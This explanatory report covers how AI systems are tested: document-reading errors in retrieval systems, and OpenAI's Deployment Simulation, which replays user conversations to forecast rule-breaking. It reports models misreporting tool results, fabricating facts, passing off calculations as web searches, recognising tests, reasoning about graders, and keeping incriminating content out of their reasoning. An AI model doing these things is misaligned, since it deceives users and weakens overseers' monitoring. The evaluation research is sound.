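The medical expert who helped write model answers for the wound-care study seldom refused to answer, and asked for clarification in only four of the 171 cases. In 36 cases, the expert described the object so that the patient could identify it, for example by saying what the tape looks like. In five more, the expert gave a test the patient could apply, such as whether the dressing covered the whole wound. A chatbot could answer the headache question the same way, by saying that a severe headache that comes on within seconds needs an ambulance. The patient would then know the most important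 thing to check, even if they never sent a second message.

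## Scanned and photographed documents

A chatbot can't use a fact that a patient never mentions. A system that answers questions from an organisation's documents can also miss a fact even when it is in the files, because several programs handle the text before it reaches a language model.

Most of these systems use a design called retrieval-augmented generation. *chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes one for physicists at CERN's ATLAS experiment that searches more than 30,000 internal documents. A typical system works in four steps.

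1. Software extracts the text of each page. If the page is an image, this takes a document reader, a program that recognises characters and tries to recover tables, formulas and the order of the paragraphs.
2. The software cuts the text into passages, often of a few hundred words.
3. When a user asks a question, a search program ranks the passages by similarity of meaning, by shared words, or by both.
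4. A language model receives the question with the top few passages and writes an answer.

To compare meanings, a neural network turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, q and d, and the program calculates

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

which is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing. Word search gives more weight to rare words. A common way to merge the two rankings is to add up 1 / (60 + rank) for each passage. A passage that both searches rank third scores 2/63, or 0.032, and beats one that only a single search finds, even in first place (1/61, or 0.016). These scores measure relevance, and a passage can be highly relevant but wrong or out of date.

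### How a reading error becomes an answer

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) gives an example from a bill of lading, the receipt for a shipment. A document reader turned the total of USD 426,370.00 into USD 420,370.00, although the page was a clean digital image. If a clerk asks for the value of that shipment, the search still finds the passage, because the shipper's name and the word "total" are intact. The language model then repeats the wrong amount, because it is well formed and next to the right label. The page also gave the amount in words, which the document reader copied correctly, so the model could detect the mismatch if both versions ended up in the same passage.

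A table can also mislead a model when every cell is correct. For example, a laboratory table might have columns for the sample, the storage temperature in °C and the maximum storage time in hours. If the table is split into passages below the headings, a later passage may contain only "Nitrate, 4, 48". A model asked how long a nitrate sample keeps may well answer "four hours" instead of 48.

Bourdin, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs*, found that lost headings in one spreadsheet were the most frequent cause of wrong answers from a system for a French environmental laboratory. The developers fixed this by giving each row its own passage and putting the column heading in front of each cell. That didn't work for a second spreadsheet, which used crosses, colours and merged cells to convey information, so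 they rewrote it by hand as sentences.

### Perfect text and machine-read text

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how errors in reading documents affect the answers AI systems give. Its test set, OHRBench, has 8,561 pages from textbooks, newspapers, manuals, academic papers, and legal, financial and administrative documents. Expert annotators corrected machine-read text to produce a perfect version of each page. GPT-4o wrote questions from the perfect text, and 8,498 of them passed the researchers' checks. The same search programs and language models then answered the questions using the perfect text and using the output of six document-reading systems. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the answers match the correct ones.

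| Source of the text | Plain-text questions | Tables | Charts | Reading order | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect text | 45.0 | 34.6 | 32.9 | 18.7 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.6 | 31.1 | 19.0 | 8.8 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 41.4 | 28.5 | 9.3 | 17.8 | 30.0 |
| GOT | 35.3 | 22.9 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 24.6 |

The best reader, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 5 points lower than perfect text did, a 14% drop. Its overall lead over MinerU is small and depends on the mix of questions. Qwen would be the better choice for an office whose documents are full of charts, but MinerU did twice as well on questions that require joining paragraphs split across columns or pages.

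Scores were low even with perfect text because the language models were small and received only two passages per question. A current system would score higher, but it's hard to predict how much reading errors would lower its score. In a further test, a larger model more often gave the right answer despite errors in the text, but it also depended more on whether the search had found the right passage.

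Zhang and colleagues separate two kinds of reading error. Semantic noise changes the content, as in the shipment total, while formatting noise only adds styling commands or lays out a table differently. They tested increasing amounts of each. Severe semantic noise cut most scores by nearly half. Formatting noise did little harm on plain text, but on tables, formulas and charts it lowered search scores by up to 12.7% and answer scores by up to 9.1%.

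Developers often judge document-reading software by edit distance, the share of characters they would have to change to correct its output. This is a poor guide to how well a system will answer questions using that output. MinerU had a lower edit distance than Marker (0.24 against 0.28), yet the search found more of the evidence in Marker's text. Edit distance counts a wrong digit in USD 420,370.00 as one error, the same as a missing comma.

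### The same pages under five conditions

For *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) printed all 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench, a public test set, then scanned them and photographed them with phones. They folded and crumpled the paper, added shadows and flash, and tilted the camera. They also photographed the pages on screens, which adds moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when a camera's pixels don't line up with the screen's. Scores are out of 100 and combine results for text, tables and formulas.

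| Reader | Scan | Warped paper | Photo of a screen | Poor lighting | Skewed photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.7 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 92.1 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 89.6 | 66.5 | 71.7 | 76.0 | 61.3 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 75.0 |

A company that tested DeepSeek-OCR 2 and Gemini-3 Pro on documents from its scanner would find them equally good, but their scores would differ by 28 points on delivery notes that its drivers photographed at an angle.

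Newer document-reading models score higher. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best of them on OHRBench, averages 86.9 over the five conditions. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) reports the developer's own figure of 95.2 for its system. Neither score measures how many questions a system would answer correctly from the extracted text.

An office would probably get lower scores than these, because Cui and colleagues retook photographs that were too blurred to read. Their test therefore screens out poor images, as happened in the Thai eye clinics. They work at Baidu, which also makes PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, the model with the highest score in their table.

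### Clean pages against photographed ones

PureDocBench, the test set from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, contains 1,475 new pages that a language model generated, including invoices, medical bills and contracts. To allow comparison, each page has a clean original, a version with artificial damage, and a "real" version that someone photographed on paper or a screen, or sent through social media as a compressed screenshot.

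| Reader | Clean | Artificial damage | Photographed or shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 75.9 | 71.8 | 62.6 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 64.5 | 59.3 | 54.2 |

The 58 document-reading systems lost an average of 3.3 points on pages with artificial damage and 11.6 points on pages with real damage. TeleOCR scored 7 points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash on clean pages but almost 7 points lower on pages with real damage. General-purpose models lost 9.3 points on average, compared with 13 to 14 for specialised readers.

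PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 leads Cui and colleagues' table but comes last in this one. It is last here even on the clean pages, so photography can't explain the difference. Developers may have tuned their readers to OmniDocBench, which has been public since 2024, whereas the PureDocBench pages are new. That would be the adaptivity gap that Recht and colleagues described for photographs. But the PureDocBench pages are also machine-generated and may have odd layouts that real offices never produce. The two tables don't show which explanation is right. Anyone choosing a reader would learn more by testing it on a few hundred of their own pages.

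### Artificial damage or a real camera

Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of artificial damage so that they could trace the decline in performance from mild to severe noise. To make the damage realistic, one annotator adjusted it until another could no longer tell the altered pages from naturally worn ones. Still, a page that looks authentic to a person may affect a document-reading system differently from a real photograph.

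The PureDocBench results suggest that real photographs are better than artificial damage for predicting how a reader will perform in use. Artificial damage identified specialised readers as the more fragile group, but it was a poor guide to individual systems. With artificial damage, Qwen3-VL-2B lost 0.6 points and Qwen3.5-397B lost 0.8, which makes them look equally robust, but on the real photographs they lost 12.3 and 6.4. Stronger artificial damage might have separated them, so the result applies only to the settings tested. In the driving tests, too, artificial fog was a weak predictor of performance in real fog.

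A tester who re-photographs a page has the clean original and so knows the right answer exactly, which is usually not possible with recordings of real fog. The extra cost is mostly paper and labour. But staged photographs vary a great deal. *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026) describes Wild-OmniDocBench, another set of folded, crumpled and re-photographed OmniDocBench pages. Xiaomi's reader scored 87.9 on it, 7 points lower than on Cui and colleagues' version. Neither set can replace an organisation's own archive, which may hold handwriting, stamps and third-generation photocopies.

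### Duplicates and old versions

Even a system that reads documents perfectly will extract rules that the organisation has since abolished. Sediqin, Thoppanahalli and colleagues (2026), in *GVD*, examined 120 guideline documents from industrial clients and found that 61 were revised versions of others in the collection. They loaded the documents one at a time, and their software compared each new rule with those from earlier versions. Of 4,396 rules, 2,719 repeated an existing rule and 187 contradicted one.

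The duplicate count is inflated because the researchers deliberately uploaded 20 documents twice. The software also makes some mistakes, though it did well on contradictions when experts checked a sample. A curated collection with one version of each document would have no conflicts between versions, so a system could score perfectly on it without having to choose between an old rule and a new one.

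Sediqin and colleagues didn't test how the clutter affects answers, but it could do harm in two ways during the search step. If a system gives the language model three passages, and the files hold three copies of last year's travel policy and one of this year's, the old copies may take all three places. Two versions of a document that differ in one word also get nearly the same similarity score. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes a question about a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a programming tool. The search also returned passages from versions 14 and 16, and version 16 marked the function as deprecated. Preferring the newest document would give the wrong answer here, and it works elsewhere only if the files carry the right dates, which the news archives in the trading tests often did not.

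Language models often fail to point out conflicts between the passages they are given. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) took questions from the logs of working systems at China Mobile and gave 13 models passages that contradicted each other. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, recognised the conflict in 44.3% of 309 cases, and GPT-4.1 in 18.5%. All 13 did better on questions that came with explicit instructions for handling conflicts. The models date from 2025, and the researchers constructed many of the conflicts because few occurred naturally in the logs.

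An answer key can go out of date. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) reports that the recorded page numbers were wrong for four of its five test documents, most likely because the publishers had replaced the files after the annotators finished. Correcting the key overturned one of the study's conclusions, and the researchers now archive the exact files.

### When the answer is not in the files

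Test questions written from a document always have an answer in it. All of OHRBench's questions are of this kind, but employees also ask about things that nobody has written down. When they do, the system should say that the files don't contain the answer.

Miao and colleagues tested this with 227 questions whose passages were on the right topic but lacked the necessary facts. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, declining to answer 42.7% of them, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined 6.6%. Explicit instructions made a statistically significant difference for only two of the 13 models. Noticing that facts are missing is harder than spotting a contradiction, since the passage still looks relevant.

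A system can also decline too often. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) included five unanswerable questions in a small test. A system that searched by meaning answered four of them. Another answered none, but it also declined eight questions that the document answered. Five questions are too few to rank the systems, but the example shows why testers need to report separately the shares of unanswerable and answerable questions that a system declines.

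Declining to answer isn't always the most useful response either. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026), a study of industrial repairs, found that when a procedure was missing, a model often adapted a very similar one. An experienced technician might welcome that if the system labels the procedure as adapted. The French laboratory would not, because its staff had ruled out any answer that contradicted the official instructions.

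The laboratory's test list had 50 questions, of which 42 could be answered from its nine procedure documents. A system that got all 42 right and invented answers to the other eight would score 100% on a conventional test while misleading staff 16% of the time. The first version gave 17 correct answers, 19 partial answers or admissions of ignorance, and 14 wrong answers. After six changes, Bourdin and colleagues report 44 correct answers, seven acceptable ones and no wrong ones, although these add up to 51. One change, an instruction to use only the information provided, improved the answers overall but turned three correct ones into statements of uncertainty.

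The final score probably overstates how well the system performs, because the developers had used the same 50 questions to find its faults. In the first week of use, it got two new questions from staff wrong, and the developers added both to the test list. They also gave users a button for reporting wrong answers. Each reported question goes to an employee with over 20 years' experience of the procedures, who supplies the right answer and checks whether it is in the files. If it isn't, the laboratory adds it.

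## Replaying real conversations before a model is released

The French laboratory improved its test by adding questions that its staff had asked. A company with millions of chatbot users can build a whole test from what its users have asked. OpenAI announced a method for this, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an earlier one, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often the replies break its rules. It uses the count to forecast how often the new model will break them in use, and can check the forecast after release.

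### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

Developers usually test a chatbot's safety on prompts they have written or chosen to provoke bad replies. A failure on such a prompt proves that the model can give a bad reply, but it helps little in estimating how often users will get one.

OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" come from real conversations in which earlier models had gone wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares results on these prompts with rates in ordinary ChatGPT use. GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the challenging prompts about harassment and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In ordinary use, about 63 replies in 100,000 broke the harassment rules and 110 broke the rules on sexual content. The challenging prompts therefore made harassment look about three times as common as disallowed sexual content, but in ordinary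 use it was a little over half as common.

Public benchmarks are also unlike ordinary traffic. AdvBench and HarmBench are sets of harmful requests that testers use to see whether a model refuses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared them with 9,089 real messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Whether similarity was measured by shared words or by meaning, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 to 0.19 against one another but less than 0.06 against the real messages.

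Some gap is expected, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. The figures may also exaggerate it. Real messages cover so many subjects that two picked at random may have little in common, and Kaur doesn't report how similar they are to one another. On another type of measure, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real messages. The comparison also leaves out deliberate attacks. Kaur points out that attackers' prompts may be much closer to the benchmarks, but there seems to be no large public collection of them to compare.

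The benchmarks can therefore test resistance to attack well and still be useless for predicting how often a model will fail in ordinary use. A model that refuses all 520 AdvBench requests may often fail on a kind of request that AdvBench doesn't contain.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Deployment Simulation has five steps.

1. OpenAI samples users' messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and deletes the rest.
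2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of unwanted behaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking.
4. For each kind of behaviour, a language model with fixed instructions grades the replies. The share it flags is the predicted rate.
5. After release, the same graders score a sample of the new model's real replies, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

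Suppose someone asks for help with a household budget, gets a reply, and then asks the chatbot to look up a tax threshold. The replay keeps those three messages, and the new model writes the fourth. It may search the web, or it may give a figure from memory and claim to have searched. The grader should flag that false claim.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published at the model's release, includes a forecast of this kind. It estimates that about 0.056% of the model's replies, or one in 1,800, might break the harassment policy. It describes the method as "still experimental" and warns of significant biases in some estimates. The figure does not account for filters and other protections outside the model, so users should see fewer such replies.

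Research on the method used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and the rest were split equally between GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the models were "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they reply. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details first.

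OpenAI excluded temporary chats, its own employees' chats, chats from business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and other companies' software that uses the models through its programming interface (API). It also left out conversations with file attachments, because its software couldn't process them. The forecasts therefore don't cover a company's customer-service bot running on GPT-5.4, or a user who uploads a badly scanned invoice.

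Removing personal details can also affect the results. GPT-5.5 seemed to invent facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that some of the apparent inventions were false alarms caused by this removal. If a name or date is missing from a conversation, a grader may not be able to tell whether the model made it up.

### The GPT-5.4 forecast

Williams and colleagues replayed conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast GPT-5.4's rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. These six behaviours illustrate the range of results.

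| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presenting a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

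The first forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, was accurate. The last was the worst of the 20, too low by a factor of 21. Chance can't explain an error that large, because a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the real rate and only three or four at the forecast rate.

In OpenAI's best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a category's real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The hard prompts did so in 7. A forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes this result to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The simulation was right in all four and the hard prompts in two. The other nine come from earlier releases, for which the researchers made their predictions retrospectively.

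Three of the hard prompts' six misses were tied scores rather than wrong predictions. All three concern extremism, where every model passed every hard prompt. Excluding these ties, the hard prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 10 cases. The simulation had no advantage for smaller changes, where it was correct in 8 of 14 cases and the hard prompts in 9. Mistakes on these changes matter less because many of the rates barely moved.

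OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its forecasts. Across three releases, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high largely because some behaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the rates would not change from GPT-5.2.

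Williams and colleagues had specified in advance how they would compare the simulation with this no-change forecast. For each behaviour, they calculated

loss = −[k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)] / n,

where p is the predicted rate and k is the number of real replies flagged out of n. The loss is smallest when p matches the real rate. Averaged over the 20 categories, the simulation's loss was slightly larger than that of the no-change forecast, so there was no evidence that the simulation was better (p = 0.66).

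This is a weak result for the method, but it depends heavily on a few categories. The formula gives more weight to common behaviours, so the 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts raised the simulation's average loss more than the 21-fold error on calculations did. The simulation would have had the lower average loss if fabricated facts were excluded, but it would have been much further behind without its success on misreported tool results.

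The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues say the categories with larger changes matter most for a release decision, but developers don't know before release which ones those will be. They could treat a large predicted change as a warning, but that isn't fully reliable. In six categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of about two or more, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in four of them.

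The table shows the forecasts that OpenAI's researchers registered on 20 April 2026, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. They had made their first predictions before release and registered them on 6 March, then improved the simulation. They say that nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April. The March predictions didn't beat the no-change forecast either (p = 0.64).

The final forecasts did better against rates estimated from hard prompts, coming closer to the actual outcomes in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't count this as confirmation because they had corrected a mistake after seeing the outcomes. The hard-prompt estimates were also crude, since each came from a line fitted to three earlier models.

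### Finding new kinds of failure

The audit in the third step matters because a grader can count only the behaviour it has instructions to look for. A behaviour that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking" first appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool as a calculator but presented the calculation as a web search. The researchers later ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the problem, so the audit would have given OpenAI a warning. The old conversations didn't need to contain the behaviour, because the new model produced it in its own replies.

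That is one success with a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new type of misalignment. The researchers conclude that no new type occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample. There is little evidence yet on whether it does. OpenAI says that the simulation can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages and that attacks by human testers are still needed for rare, severe failures.

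### Old conversations and unfaithful surroundings

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the test doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with a second replay, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. Then

real rate / forecast = (second replay / forecast) × (real rate / second replay).

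The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using old conversations, since the model and the test software are the same in both replays. The second measures the effect of the test environment, since the conversations come from the right period. The two effects can cancel out. If old conversations double a forecast and the test environment halves it, the forecast will be correct by luck.

The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore have lowered the rate by a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and the software that serves users, which they say they have since fixed.

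A developer can look for the same problem before release by comparing the old model's simulated and real rates. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 had a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, but its real rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion would have raised it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. For sexual content, however, the same correction would have lowered the forecast from 92 to about 81, further from the real rate of 110.

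Old conversations caused smaller errors, but those errors may be harder to remove. The conversations with GPT-5.2 ended on 31 January, and the researchers measured GPT-5.4's real rates from 12 to 26 March. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may have come from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions. The researchers suggest using only the most recent conversations, which should help with gradual changes in use. It wouldn't help if a new model could do something its predecessor couldn't, because nobody would have asked for it yet.

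The replay also ends after one reply, so it can't show whether a user would have objected to a fabricated fact, or how the new model would have behaved after twenty messages of its own. The researchers simulated several turns in early experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the estimates. Even so, a behaviour such as encouraging emotional dependence may develop over a long conversation, and a replay could miss it because an older model wrote all the earlier replies.

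### Simulated tools

Replay is harder for agents, which act through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read and change files, run programs and contact other computers. By the time of the replay, the files and websites will have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write what each tool would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult

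- the original run, so that it could give the same answer to the same request and reproduce failures such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run many commands for real
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- network services in read-only form.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the start of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of them. A judge that couldn't tell the endings apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. In a similar test in the GPT-5.5 system card, the judge picked the simulation 47.5% of the time.

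GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so it may have been a poor judge of its own mistakes. The researchers had adjusted the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and a judge not involved in this process might do better. The original run is also less useful when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one, as a much more capable model might.

Realistic endings matter only because they help to estimate rates accurately. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of unwanted behaviour were close to those in real use, which OpenAI described as "just about, within error bars". For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted more misaligned behaviour in most categories, nearly all of it of low severity. The paper doesn't report how these predictions compared with GPT-5.5's later behaviour at OpenAI.

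OpenAI has continued to use the method. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing two models requires less realism than forecasting how one will behave, because an error that affects both equally won't change which does better.

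### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

A good result is less reassuring if the model behaves well only when its input looks like a test. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's replies from real conversations, replays and standard evaluations, then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify each as real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

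| Source of the replies | Classed as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0.84% |

Many of the tests were recognizable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the model mistook for tests often involved school assignments or users trying out what ChatGPT could do.

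Models don't always reason differently when a test is recognisable. GPT-5.2 classified almost all the mathematics problems as tests when asked, but it rarely thought about grading while solving them, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested. Recognisable tests are a more serious problem when they measure honesty or obedience, because the model could choose to behave differently.

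Averages across these tests can mislead, though. GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned being in an evaluation in 26.8% of the scheming tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Nearly all of the mentions in the scheming tests came from one of the 15 sets, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 tests. Eight of the sets had none.

The replay result is good evidence that real users' messages remove the obvious clues. It doesn't prove that a model can't tell a replay from real use, because the researchers didn't ask GPT-5.2 to choose between the two. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations. In a forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversations and might notice the difference in style.

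The lower rates in replays may even mean that the replays left out too many of the problems that arise in real use. In the comments on the forum post, one reader asked what made models mention evaluation in a replay. A reply suggested that they often do so when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and that this explains why replays without simulated tools had lower rates than real use.

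The test may need repeating for newer models. Transformer, an AI news publication, reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and OpenAI's system card lists this awareness of evaluation as a limitation of its alignment tests.

### Checks by outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to the models to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues had each of three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the results with real rates in ChatGPT.

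Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old, but too unreliable to decide between models with similar rates.

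*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines the WildChat results in more detail and adds two models. With WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use. But prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, including calculator hacking, than for the other behaviours. WildChat contains few conversations that call for tools or long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

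Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect some kinds of deception. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a grader will probably always struggle to identify a deliberate falsehood from the reply alone.

Researchers can also use WildChat to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). Petri is meant to find rare and serious misconduct, while WildChat consists mostly of short everyday chats, so Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may partly measure general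 quality.

The paper acknowledges that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better check for this bias.

The same concern applies to the main study, in which OpenAI ran its own models, graded them with GPT-5 and supplied the real rates. The graders had passed earlier checks, but agreement between a forecast and the later rate is not evidence that the graders are accurate. If a grader misses half of all harassing replies, it will miss them both in the replay and in real use. The forecast may then match the measured rate even though the true rate is twice as high.

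Graders that rely on a model's reasoning may also become less sensitive as models change. The GPT-6 Astra system card states that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Serious flags on the Codex tasks could therefore have fallen partly because graders missed a larger share of the misbehavior, although Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other tests.

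No one outside OpenAI seems to have replicated Deployment Simulation yet. *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, an article in The Decoder, relays OpenAI's figures without testing them. Outsiders can repeat the WildChat replay with their own graders, but to check its forecasts they would need real rates from ChatGPT, measured by someone who can read a sample of the private conversations.

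## How to build a test set from a system's own inputs

OpenAI could replay ChatGPT conversations because it had kept them. Other organisations can also build tests from their own systems' inputs, usually with fewer records and less money for labelling. For example, a hypothetical company has 400 cameras at three factories, and its software decides whether to ship, repair or scrap each metal bracket that passes on a conveyor belt. About a million brackets pass each month, and one in 200 is cracked and should be scrapped.

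### Recording the decision

The company starts by writing down what the software decides and when. Here the software must choose one of three chutes within 0.4 seconds of the photograph. It uses the photograph, a part number from a barcode reader, and a thickness reading from a laser gauge. A thickness reading that arrives half a second after the photograph is a missing input, even though it will be in the factory's records that evening.

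The company then logs every input as it stood at that moment, keeping the original photograph rather than a cropped or compressed copy, along with its arrival time, the software version and the decision. If someone corrects a part number the next day, the company adds the correction as a new entry and keeps the old one. Otherwise a later test would give the software information it didn't have when it made the decision, as revised profit figures did in the trading backtests.

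The log also needs to include bad photographs. If the cameras save only sharp ones, the test set will leave out the blurred ones, just as the eye-screening scores left out ungradable images. Some photographs never reach the log, for instance when a camera loses its network connection. The company can't recover these, but it can count them by comparing the log with a mechanical counter on the belt. Suppose 2% of brackets have no photograph in the log and the software is correct on 90% of the rest. Its accuracy over all brackets is then between 88.2%, if it got every missing case wrong, and 90.2%, if it got them all right.

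### How many cases

A random draw from the whole log gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy, but it may include only a few brackets from the smallest factory or the night shift. The company therefore divides the log by factory, camera, shift and surface (dry or oily) and draws at random from each group.

If the cases are independent, the number it needs is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected accuracy, d is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate an accuracy of 90% to within 2 points, the company needs 865 cases. A margin of one point would take four times as many.

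Photographs from the same camera are not independent, because a smear on the lens can spoil all of them. To allow for this, the company multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of photographs per camera and ρ is the correlation between results from the same camera. With 20 photographs per camera and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so the company needs about 2,510 photographs from 126 cameras.

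The company could get the same precision from fewer photographs in total by using more cameras and taking fewer photographs from each. Seven photographs from each of 200 cameras, 1,400 in all, would be enough. With only 30 cameras, even an unlimited number of photographs would be worth no more than 30 / 0.1 = 300 independent ones, so the margin of error could never fall below 3.4 points.

The same reasoning applies to factories. The company can measure accuracy at each of its three factories, but three are too few to predict accuracy at a fourth. Results for Epic's original sepsis model varied so much across nine hospitals that someone who had seen the results from only three could easily have missed the best or the worst.

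Another formula is useful when the software makes no mistakes in a sample. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives the rule of thumb for driving mileage. If the software correctly scraps all 300 cracked brackets in a sample, the company can be 95% confident that the software misses fewer than 1% of brackets like them.

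### Rare conditions

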